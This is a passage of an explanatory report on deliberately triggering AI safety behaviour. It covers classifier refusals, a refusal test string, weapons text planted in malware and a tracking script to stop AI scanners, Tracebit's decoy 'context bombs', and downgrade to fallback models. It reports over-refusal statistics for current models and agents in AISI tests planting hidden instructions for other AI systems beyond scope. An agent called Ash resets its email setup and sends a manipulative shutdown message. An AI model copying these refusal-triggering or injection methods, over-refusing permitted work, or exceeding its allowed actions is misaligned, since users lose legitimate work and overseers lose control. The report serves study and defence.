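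In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, the Waymo was hit from behind 13 times and hit the other vehicle twice. Its rate of being hit was still 40% lower than that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymos may therefore be hit about as often as other cars, but the data don't support the idea that their caution makes such crashes much more common.

The study covers a period before Waymo offered driverless rides on freeways, where an unexpected stop is most dangerous. Its results also depend on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. The figures for individual cities range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

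Waymos hit the car in front at a low rate, which also suggests that close cut-ins seldom end in a crash on ordinary streets. If drivers are using the Waymo's caution to get ahead, its passengers probably just lose a little time, usually.

### How common is it?

Drivers appear to commonly accept smaller gaps ahead of self-driving cars. This happens during ordinary lane changes in the Waymo recordings, and there was a similar effect in the Dutch experiment, where the car only looked self-driving. It is unknown how many of these drivers mean to exploit the car. Queue-jumping at stop signs may also be common, since drivers and companies have described it for years, but nobody has published figures on how often it happens.

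Deliberate attacks on robotaxis seem to be rare. Only one of the 78 serious crashes appears to have been intentional, in a period when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. Most attempts to block a car would not appear in crash reports, because the car usually stops without crashing. Serious crashes caused by excessive caution are also rare, with at most a handful among the 78.

Other dangers remain predictions. There are no documented cases of someone using harmless roadside objects to shut down a robotaxi service, although Wan and colleagues suggest a rival company might have a motive. Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will slow self-driving cars to a crawl in city centres has not come true either, but robotaxi fleets may still be too small to test it. Waymo could use its own recordings to measure the everyday cases, by counting how often its cars brake for someone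 without the right of way and comparing this with human-driven cars on the same streets.

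## How can text make a language model refuse legitimate work?

A passage of text can stop a language model in much the same way that a traffic cone can stop a robotaxi. Suppose a company uses an agent to sort incident reports, and one report describes malware that the security team has already removed. The report and the task are both legitimate, but the report has much of the same content as a request for help with malware, so a safeguard may misclassify it as one.

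### Where a refusal can arise

The company's application sends the report, along with the agent's instructions, to the provider that runs the model. The provider may first check whether the input is acceptable. In documentation from 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed this check as one of three sources of refusals, along with the model itself and a *classifier*, a guardrail that sorts text into categories such as harmless and potentially harmful.

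If the classifier flags the report before the model starts, the model never processes it. Otherwise, the model reads the report and may write a refusal itself. The classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and some providers filter the finished answer.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, an application receives a classifier refusal as a normal response with a label, not as an error. By checking for the label, the application can skip the report, try another model or stop. Otherwise it might treat an empty reply as a finished job. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that in Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents, a refusal ends the turn and leaves the session idle.

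*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) counts how many refusals came from a classifier and how many from the model itself. Six models received 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. With Claude Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790. The test sets' makers had labelled 517 of the 794 blocked prompts as benign. Classifiers blocked 146 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for two Gemini models, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

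For about half of Opus 5's refusals, then, the model's ability to understand the text made no difference. In the malware example, the model might have recognised that the report describes a problem the team has solved, but the classifier had already blocked the request. A more capable model behind the same classifier would not prevent these refusals.

The model's own refusals don't always follow from careful reading either. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The first sentence of the model's reasoning largely determined whether it would refuse a harmful request, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. Larger models may deliberate more. But Jordan also cites research showing that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately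 from the decision to refuse it, so a model could in principle represent a text as harmless and still refuse.

### Why agents are more exposed than chatbots

An agent reads untrusted content, and any of it could contain a trigger. It also sends many more requests than a person in a chat. If a safeguard wrongly flags one request in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption is about 1% for a chat of ten requests and about 18% for an agent that sends 200.

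The requests aren't independent, though, because an agent usually sends the whole record of its work with each new one. Once the malware report is in that record, the classifier checks it again at every step. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that resending a refused request to the same model just produces another refusal, because the refused content is still in the history. A person in a chat can delete the last message and carry on, but an agent that has read forty documents may have to work out which one caused the problem, since the refusal notice gives only a policy area, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation.

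A refusal that stays in the history can also affect the model's own later decisions. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions that called for a negative opinion about some type of institution. After an attempt to make them refuse an unrelated request, five of the nine answered 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points less often. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer rate fell from 59% to 35%. Two of the Claude Opus models answered more often, and two other Claude models showed no clear change.

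A harmless earlier question also lowered the compliance rate on all nine models, so part of the drop may come from having any earlier exchange. On requests from the public test sets, however, a harmless earlier question made little difference, while an earlier refused request still tended to lower compliance. This makes it more likely that the refusal itself has an effect, at least on some models.

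Agents are also less able than human users to avoid refusals by rephrasing their requests. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote each to ask for an explanation of the topic instead. The models then answered 263 of them every time. An explanation may satisfy a curious user, but an agent that has to deliver working code still needs the code.

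Other agents may need the code that a model refuses to write. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes protein-design systems in which a language model passes results from one specialised program to the next. A refusal at any step ends the whole process. The paper cites a test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task, although the programs were available.

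Agents that don't exchange results can still depend on the same guardrail. *From Shield to Target* used planted text to slow guardrails down, and found that a single document could delay other agents by tying up the guardrail they shared. The effect could also persist from one coding session to the next. The attacker needed no access to the agents or to the guardrail's internals, and text developed against one open model also worked on eight others.

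### Blocking requests on purpose

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* measured how many legitimate requests an attacker could block with different kinds of access. The strongest outside attacker could insert text into a user's requests and study a copy of the safeguard. A weaker one could insert text but see only the safeguard's replies. A third corrupted the model's training data. A fourth trained the model to refuse whenever a chosen phrase appeared, then inserted that phrase into users' requests.

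The safeguards included Llama Guard, a series of guardrail models that anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are trained to refuse some requests. The legitimate requests were general questions, programming tasks, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of these requests that the safeguards blocked under each attack, with ranges where the study tested several settings. A dash means the study gives no result.

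| Attacker's access | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts text, has a copy of the safeguard | 82–99% | – | – |
| Inserts text, sees only replies | 51–87% | 16–53% | 12–16% |
| Corrupts training data | – | 57% | 2% |
| Corrupts training data and inserts text | – | 78% | 13% |

Attackers did much better when they had a copy of the safeguard, and text developed against one safeguard often failed on another. Text that made Llama Guard 3 block nearly every request made its predecessor block 66% of requests and GPT-4o only 0.7%. The attack worked about 20 percentage points more often on Llama Guard 3 than on the first version, so newer guardrails were not necessarily harder to trigger. The study suggests that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons more, but did not test this.

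These figures don't show how often a planted web page would stop an agent, because the attacker in the study changes the template that the user's software adds to every request, for example through a software flaw or a fake download. Someone with that much access could often do worse things, although a short, odd phrase in a template might go unnoticed for longer. It is much easier to plant text in the untrusted content an agent reads, but the attacker then has less control over what surrounds it.

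Two existing defences against jailbreaks lowered the attack's success rate but did not solve the problem. One makes random changes to the request before the safeguard checks it, and the other adds text designed to counteract an attack. In some versions, the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones when there was no attack. The study therefore recommends ordinary security measures, and advises users to inspect their software by hand if many requests suddenly fail.

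### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Even without an attacker, models refuse some harmless requests. An early test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In Jordan's measurements from August 2026, current models hardly ever refuse these prompts. Two harder tests, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, still cause many false refusals. The figures below are percentages of each test's prompts. Opus 5 has two rows because it was the only model with a substantial number of classifier blocks.

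| Source of the refusal | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, classifier | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, model | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Opus 5 and its classifier together refused about 24% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If only the refusals written by the model were counted, Opus 5 would look like the least cautious system on the benchmark. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will finish its work needs the combined figure.

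These percentages don't measure how often models refuse legitimate requests in everyday use, because the tests' makers chose prompts that are easy to misread. They also understate how often someone could cause refusals on purpose. The right inserted text made Llama Guard 3 block 97% of ordinary requests, a rate that would make it useless in normal operation. A low rate of accidental refusals therefore doesn't show that a system can resist text designed to cause them.

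Refusals also depend heavily on the subject and the provider. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. Each task appeared in three prompts, one for an ordinary human protein, one for a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one for a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Individual models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. Some refusals may have been justified, since two thirds of the prompts involved riskier proteins.

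To separate good judgement from general caution, the researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate for the ordinary proteins from its rate for the riskiest group. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones. Three models with low refusal rates are not good examples to follow, because they refused only about 1% of a separate set of prompts that any safe model should decline.

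Almost all of the Claude models' refusals in this test gave the same reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals come from Anthropic's access system rather than each model's own reasoning about the case. That fits Jordan's finding for Opus 5. Since the early attack study, then, steerers have become able to trigger the access system as well as the model's trained-in refusals, at least with Anthropic.

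### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. Classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

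That figure covers every trigger, justified or not, and Anthropic did not say how many of the requests were harmless, so it is not a rate of false refusals. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and averages over users who never mention biology or security. Refusals were much more common for people who work in those fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluation company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

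Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Someone who finds a minor way around the classifiers then usually reaches only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a steerer can now trigger refusals with a wider range of innocent text.

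Reports of jailbreaks can lead developers to block more harmless requests. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic made this change even though it considered the problem minor, having found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

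Better classifiers can block fewer harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers gained less than people with questions about their lab results. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

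Anthropic's pricing is another hint about where false refusals remain common. When a model refuses before producing any output, Anthropic charges for the refusal only in categories where it has measured few false positives. As of September 2026, these categories included biology but not cybersecurity, so the company in the malware example would probably not be charged for its refusal.

### When another model takes over

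Many flagged requests to Fable 5 are answered by a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, rather than refused. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. It is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who build on the model have to switch it on.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Falling back to another model therefore prevents most of the drop in score that stopping at a refusal would cause on this test.

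The classifier can also switch the work to a different model. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The switch may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contained different tasks, and many in the second group were scientific. But changing models during a long task can hurt the result. If the classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the new model receives the text written so far but not the first model's reasoning.

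For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model, as long as the developer has left fallback on. In the malware example, Opus might sort the remaining reports, including those about broken printers. Other agents on the same job stay with Fable 5, so the finished work can come from more than one model.

People may not notice when a request has been downgraded to another model. At launch, Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about developing AI models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made these fallbacks visible after researchers complained. The response now names the model that answered, but a person who reads only an agent's final summary might not see it.

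A fallback can also fail. Some categories have no recommended replacement, and if the replacement is overloaded, the original refusal stands. Developers who use several agents have to turn on fallback for each agent's requests, or one agent without it can still stop the job.

### Can a refusal direct an agent?

Experiments show that text can make a language model stop working on a task, but there is much less evidence that someone can use a refusal to steer an agent to a chosen outcome. Pushing a robot off course moves it somewhere else, but a refusal only removes one option, and what happens next depends on the application.

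An attacker can choose quite precisely which answers to block. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), a system that answers questions from retrieved documents retrieved the planted documents for more than 97% of the questions they targeted, and never for unrelated questions. An attacker could therefore try to suppress answers about one product or court case while everything else worked normally. Users would have less reason to suspect an attack than if the whole service failed.

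Someone can steer an agent's choice by making it refuse the alternatives, if there are only a few. Suppose an agent compares bids from two suppliers and skips any document that causes a refusal. If one bid causes a refusal, the other wins. With ten suppliers, the steerer would have to trigger refusals on nine bids to be sure which one wins. The steerer also has to know that the application skips such documents, because it might instead stop and ask a person. There appear to be no published experiments of this kind. The shopping agents that Davidson and colleagues steered never refused, and changing the agents' rankings gave the seller finer control than a refusal could.

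A fallback is more predictable, because the developer has decided in advance which model takes over. Someone who can trigger the classifier can move an agent to a less capable model, and may keep it there for the rest of the task. This could help a competitor who wants worse results, or an attacker who finds the replacement easier to deceive. One of Anthropic's partners found that Opus 4.8 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5 against harmful cybersecurity requests. But that test concerned misuse by the person giving the instructions, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is easier for a third party to mislead. The steerer can't choose the replacement or what it writes, so they would have to combine a forced fallback with another form of influence to produce a particular result.

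## Who has used refusals against AI systems, and did it work?

People outside research laboratories have also tried to make language models refuse, including a blogger, someone on Wikipedia, malware authors and a security company. Nearly all of them only wanted the AI system to stop, which is the easiest effect to achieve. Their triggers often worked in tests, but it is less clear how often they work in real use, or whether stopping the model got these people what they wanted.

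### A test string for developers

Anthropic published the simplest trigger, a string of characters that always made Claude refuse. When a classifier stops one of Claude's answers partway through, the application may receive half a sentence and no explanation. The string lets developers test whether their software handles this without having to write a dangerous request.

The string had no alarming content. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom compares it to a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test their scanners. But the string also worked in untrusted content, so anyone who could get it into text that Claude read could stop Claude from answering, as Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Like other refused content, the string kept causing refusals for as long as it stayed in the conversation's history.

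Aphyr, a blogger who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added the string to every page of the blog. When asked what was on one of these pages, Claude's app paused the chat and showed a notice that safety filters had flagged it. Aphyr expected the full effect to take a few days, because Claude often reads a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again.

This shows that the string could keep Claude from discussing the blog, but not that it reduced the spam. A spammer could use another company's model, or post comments without having a model read the page. The string also kept Claude from summarizing posts for readers.

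The Wikipedia case had a clearer effect on its target, a Claude-based AI agent called tom. The agent regularly fetched its talk page, where other editors can leave messages. Someone posted the string there with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch." According to clawtom, every session that then fetched the page ended immediately.

Finding the cause took twelve hours. The sessions ended without an error message, and the logs listed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because text from earlier visits was still in its stored context. The fix was to clear that context and add a filter that replaces the string before the model reads it. The post is written as the agent's own account, which is weaker evidence than a published log, but the failure it describes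 fits Frichette's explanation of how the string worked.

Frichette also describes uses for the string besides keeping Claude off a page. If a company used Claude to check its customers' messages for rule violations, a customer could prevent the check by putting the string in a message. Claude's reaction would also reveal that the company was using it. Frichette cites one report of malware that carried the string.

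By May 2026 the string no longer caused refusals. Anthropic could disable it without making Claude less safe, because its only purpose was testing. The company can't also exempt all text about weapons, because its safeguards have to catch some of it.

### Weapons text in malware

Security teams increasingly ask language models whether code is malicious, and malware authors have responded by writing text for those models. One approach is prompt injection, which means planting an instruction for the model. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) mentions malware from 2025 that included a message to any AI tool inspecting it, claiming the program was harmless. A newer approach is to make the model refuse, so that it gives no verdict.

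In June 2026 this tactic appeared in a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through code packages that programmers download. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a file that opened with text about classified weapons documents, followed by the malicious code in scrambled form. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of another sample, which had its alarming text in a comment, a part of a program that the computer skips, so the text did not affect what the malware did.

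Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the Shai-Hulud file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time, whether the file arrived through the chatbot, the API or a coding agent. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the planted text and the scrambled code.

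The blocked models may still have detected the malware. Their answers identified the suspicious code and even the planted text as they appeared on the screen, but the guardrail then replaced each unfinished answer with a refusal.

A refusal helps the malware only if the scanning software treats "no answer" as "nothing found". If a file causes a refusal, Cohen recommends checking it another way, such as running it in an isolated environment or having a person read it. The planted text would then draw attention to the file.

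The trick also did nothing against conventional detection. Cohen lists several warning signs that can be spotted without a language model. For example, the package supposedly contained only descriptions of data types, which have nothing to run, yet it ran a script when installed. According to the analysis Schneier quotes, tools that search for known patterns, measure how scrambled a file is or watch what a program does still work, and the text is a practical trick only against careless systems that rely on a language model first.

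ESET, a security company, found a separate case in an attack on a target in Ukraine, which it attributes to UAC-0099, a group it describes as aligned with Russia. The attackers used a script to download and install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. A comment in the script contained a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET takes this as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, and notes that the group also checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks.

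ESET describes an attempt but doesn't report whether any AI scanner refused to read the script. Cohen shows that some widely used models would refuse a file of this kind, but tested only one file, and such results can change when a company adjusts its guardrails. Neither reports a victim who installed malware because a scanner refused. How often the trick succeeds is therefore largely unknown.

Adding a comment takes attackers almost no effort, but unlike a seller's planted product warning, it can expose them. Ordinary software has little reason to contain a request for nuclear weapons advice, so a simple word search could find the file. Cohen suggests treating such text as itself evidence that the file is malicious.

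### A tracking script with alarming names

In October 2026 the same kind of content appeared in code that was not malware. Many websites run *fingerprinting* scripts, which tell one visitor's browser from another's, often to detect automated visitors. A common method is to have the browser draw a picture and measure the result, which differs slightly between computers.

veritas (2026), in *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, describes a visit by an automated program to 10,000 websites to collect such pictures. One of the most attractive came from a script on a domain called Servicepipe. Much of the code had the meaningless names that are usual in scripts whose makers don't want others to understand them. But one function had a name about calculating a lethal dose of ricin, a poison, for a water supply, and the code near it contained a sentence about lethal doses.

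A function's name normally doesn't affect what a program does. The most likely reason for choosing this one is to stop people from using a language model to analyse the script. People who run bots want to know what such a script checks so that they can fake the right answers, and a model can save them much of the work. The name alone doesn't prove this motive, but it is hard to think of another practical use for it.

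The trigger is more closely tied to the code here than in the malware. An analyst can delete a comment before giving a file to a model, but deleting a function's name would break the program. In June, a reader commenting on Schneier's post had pointed out that names reach a language model just as comments do. Still, tools that replace every name with a neutral one are common, and they would remove the word "ricin" from any name. The analyst would have to remove the alarming sentence separately.

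Names like these would probably stop some models and not others. The weapons text in Cohen's tests always blocked Claude but never had that effect on ChatGPT, so an analyst whose first model refuses may only have to try a second. A person can also see anything in the names that a model can. veritas noticed the ricin function just by looking through the file, and a post about it then drew far more attention to the script than an ordinary script would have received.

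### Forbidden topics against AI hackers

The best measurements come from Tracebit, a London company that sells *canaries*, decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them. Hajdari's *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* describes a May 2026 study in which Tracebit let ten AI models attack a simulated company network 951 times. In 95.9% of the attempts, a canary raised the alarm before the attacker gained administrator access, which gives control of the whole account. The median warning time was only eight minutes, so Tracebit looked for a way to make the decoy stop the attacker as well.

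Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports a test of "context bombs", short texts placed in a canary, or decoy, to trigger the safeguards of any AI agent that reads them. The researchers built a cloud account with about 300 resources, such as databases and stored passwords, and with weaknesses that allowed ten routes of attack. They gave each agent a login with few privileges and told it to explore the account fully, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and act stealthily where possible. Some runs used an account without decoys, while the others added one fake secret containing a context bomb. The researchers told the agents nothing about either condition.

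The table shows how many runs achieved each outcome. An "attack route" here means any one of the ten, including minor ones.

| Model | Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five models | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five models | At least one attack route | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
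| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack route | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack route | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack route | 80% | 22% |

The most serious attacks decreased the most. An agent trying to get administrator access usually has to search the account thoroughly, so it is likely to read the decoy. A minor attack may finish before the agent reaches it. Every run that completed an attack route also set off the alarm, so defenders were warned even when the text failed to stop the agent.

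Tracebit did 152 runs in total, or about 15 for each model in each condition if they were divided evenly. Even if all 15 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. The drop for Opus is far too large to be chance, but a result of 0% doesn't guarantee that Opus would always fail.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the account without a context bomb had no decoy. Some agents might have behaved differently after finding even a harmless decoy. Cox mentions that in Tracebit's earlier work, agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes, so an odd-looking secret might make an agent more careful without triggering a refusal. This is unlikely to explain a fall from 93% to zero, but a third condition with a harmless decoy would have shown whether it did.

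Some of the texts combined a forbidden topic with urgent notes to AI agents or imitation system commands. Tracebit found that in many cases this worked better than the topic alone, so part of the effect may come from prompt injection.

Finding texts that worked took considerable effort, because texts that caused a refusal on their own mostly failed when an agent read them in the middle of an attack, after a lot of other material. Tracebit tried many candidates on agents doing routine work in a smaller simulated account, discarded most and took the best to the full test. The malware authors may have had an easier task, since a scanner that receives a single file has little other text to process alongside the planted text.

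The topics that worked depended on who provided the model. Texts about dangerous biology reliably stopped Claude and Gemini. Chinese-language texts about political topics that are sensitive in China worked best on the Chinese models, which Tracebit used through Chinese providers. Tracebit largely avoided texts about hacking, because an agent that had already broken into an account had shown it was willing to hack.

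An independent study suggests that ordinary questions can set off the political triggers even when nobody is trying to stop the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about a headline on the imprisonment of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong media owner. The answer broke off with "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened when they asked about research into topics that language models avoid.

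Hajdari argues that Chinese developers will find it hard to remove political restrictions, because these exist for regulatory reasons. This would make the defence last longer against attackers who use those companies' services. If an attacker runs a downloaded model privately, there is no provider's filter to trigger, and the attacker can also use a version with its safety training removed. Tracebit has not tested such versions, so it is unknown how well they attack or whether the texts stop them.

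Tracebit has not tested OpenAI's models either, and Claude Fable 5's guardrails prevented the test. Anthropic had given Tracebit an exception that let Opus 4.8 take part in the simulated attacks, but the biological texts still stopped the model. The most relevant test still missing is one where the attacker knows about the method. Tracebit has published its texts, so an attacker could filter them out, much as the Wikipedia agent's software came to filter the test string. A person supervising the agent could also restart it and tell it to leave that secret alone.

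Tracebit sells the canaries and has added context bombs to its product, so it has an interest in good results. It says the method will not stop every attack, and the study doesn't include any real attacks. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) gives a reason to expect similar methods to keep working. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions, and that developers may never fully fix this. Companies can therefore use the same weakness to interfere with attackers' agents that attackers use to mislead theirs.

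A company's own agents could also set off a context bomb. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect models from providers the company doesn't use. It also expects that an agent doing legitimate work will usually read only the one secret it needs.

### Has an AI agent chosen this tactic by itself?

In all these cases, a person decided to plant the trigger. An AI agent could do the same to another agent, for example to slow down a competitor or avoid a check on its own work. *Agents of Chaos* is a good place to look for this, because Shapira and colleagues left six agents running for two weeks with email accounts, file storage and shared chat channels, while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The study describes individual incidents and does not estimate how often they would occur.

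In several of the incidents, people used an agent's caution to steer it. In one, an agent called Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them reasonably complained, but then rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash removed the names from its stored memory, showed what it had deleted and finally agreed to leave the chat server. It also refused to respond to other people until its owner told it that it could stay. However, it would not delete its whole memory file. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training to respond helpfully to people in distress made Ash's concessions possible.

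In another incident, a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it tried to protect the secret by resetting its entire email setup, with the researcher's approval. The reset left the secret in the online mailbox but cut off Ash's email, and its owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

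False alarms didn't always work. A researcher wrote to two other agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. If the agents had believed this, they would have stopped obeying their real owner. Both rejected the message as a manipulation attempt. But they checked it by asking the account that had supposedly been taken over, so they would probably have rejected a true warning too.

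One agent, Ash, sent another, Flux, a manipulative email to try to make it shut down, but the idea came from a researcher. The researcher had persuaded Ash to adopt a shared "constitution", which outsiders could edit, and had then added a special day on which Ash was to try to get other agents to shut down. This shows that a person can recruit one agent to work against another, but not that an agent would think of doing so unprompted.

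The closest thing to an unprompted case was a friendly warning between two AI agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher had asked both to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira complied. Their owner then reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira replied that it would stop carrying out such requests from her.

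Doug's warning had therefore made Mira refuse future requests, though nobody had told Doug to give it. An agent trying to steer Mira could have done the same, but the warning was accurate as far as Doug could tell, and nothing suggests that Doug gained by it or was trying to direct Mira towards some other end. It would look much more like steering if an agent gave such warnings mainly about its rivals' requests, or when its own records showed no danger.

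A related experiment, in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), studied groups of four agents that shared a limited resource such as a fishing ground. One agent in each group behaved uncooperatively in one of six ways, such as making threats or moving first to leave the others with worse options. None of the six involved triggering another agent's refusals. The researchers also scripted the behaviour in advance, so the experiment shows how much damage an uncooperative agent can do, but not what an agent would choose to do.

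AI agents have already tried to manipulate other AI systems by means other than triggering refusals. Scientific American reported on UK AI Security Institute tests in which agents had internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took actions outside the test's intended scope, including planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. The aim was to make those systems obey, and the article mentions no attempt to make one refuse.

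None of these experiments clearly shows an agent deciding by itself to trigger another agent's safety behaviour in order to direct it. To look for such a case, researchers could give two agents competing goals, have each read text the other writes, and let the agents choose their own methods. The researchers would also need to record what information each agent had when it raised an alarm, because a sincere warning and a tactical one can have the same wording.

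## Can benign uses be told apart from adversarial ones?

A drone fleet operator and a robot thief can use almost the same manoeuvre. The drone cage of Petruzziello and colleagues uses a hijacked drone's own collision avoidance to contain it, and the attacking robot of Li and colleagues traps its victim in much the same way.

A *benign use* of a safety behaviour serves a purpose that can be defended to those affected, and an *adversarial use* wrongs the target, its owner or third parties. Most people would call the drone cage benign and the robot trap adversarial. It is harder to explain the difference, and harder still for a machine to detect it while being steered.

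### Three matched pairs

Any proposed criterion should distinguish cases where the act is nearly the same and only the purpose differs. The drone cage and the robot trap are such a pair if the thief in the second case wants an empty delivery robot.

In a second pair of cases, one driver merges firmly into a small gap, and the driver behind brakes to make room. Another driver pulls in just as closely, waits for the car behind to stop, then reverses into it and claims on the insurance. The SUV driver who reversed into a Waymo did much the same, though not necessarily for money.

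In the last pair, the blogger Aphyr used Anthropic's test string to keep Claude away, and the Shai-Hulud worm's developers apparently used text about weapons to keep AI scanners away.

### Six criteria

The table applies six criteria to each case. A "yes" counts towards calling the case benign.

| Criterion | Drone cage | Robot trap | Firm merge | Staged crash | Blog | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
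| The steerer's purpose is defensible | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The target loses little | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The trigger is real | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The target's owner agrees | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Third parties come to little harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The steerer could admit the tactic openly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

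Purpose and openness distinguish the benign use from the adversarial one in every pair. Whether the trigger is real doesn't distinguish them in any pair, and the other three criteria do so in one pair each. Adding up the answers doesn't help, because the blogger and the robot thief both score two.

Purpose was bound to distinguish benign from adversarial uses in these pairs, since they keep the act the same and vary its purpose. It is less reliable elsewhere. The activists who put traffic cones on robotaxis presumably meant well. Wang, Lyu and Dolan also meant well when their simulated car blocked a driver to get that driver into a faster lane, but the driver had no say in it.

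A selfish purpose isn't necessarily hostile. The merging driver only wants to get ahead, which seems acceptable because the driver has a right to use the lane. Likewise, the fleet operator has a right to its drone and the blogger can decide who reads the blog, but the thief has no right to the robot. So judging a purpose often requires first deciding who is entitled to what, and the movement of a car or drone doesn't show that.

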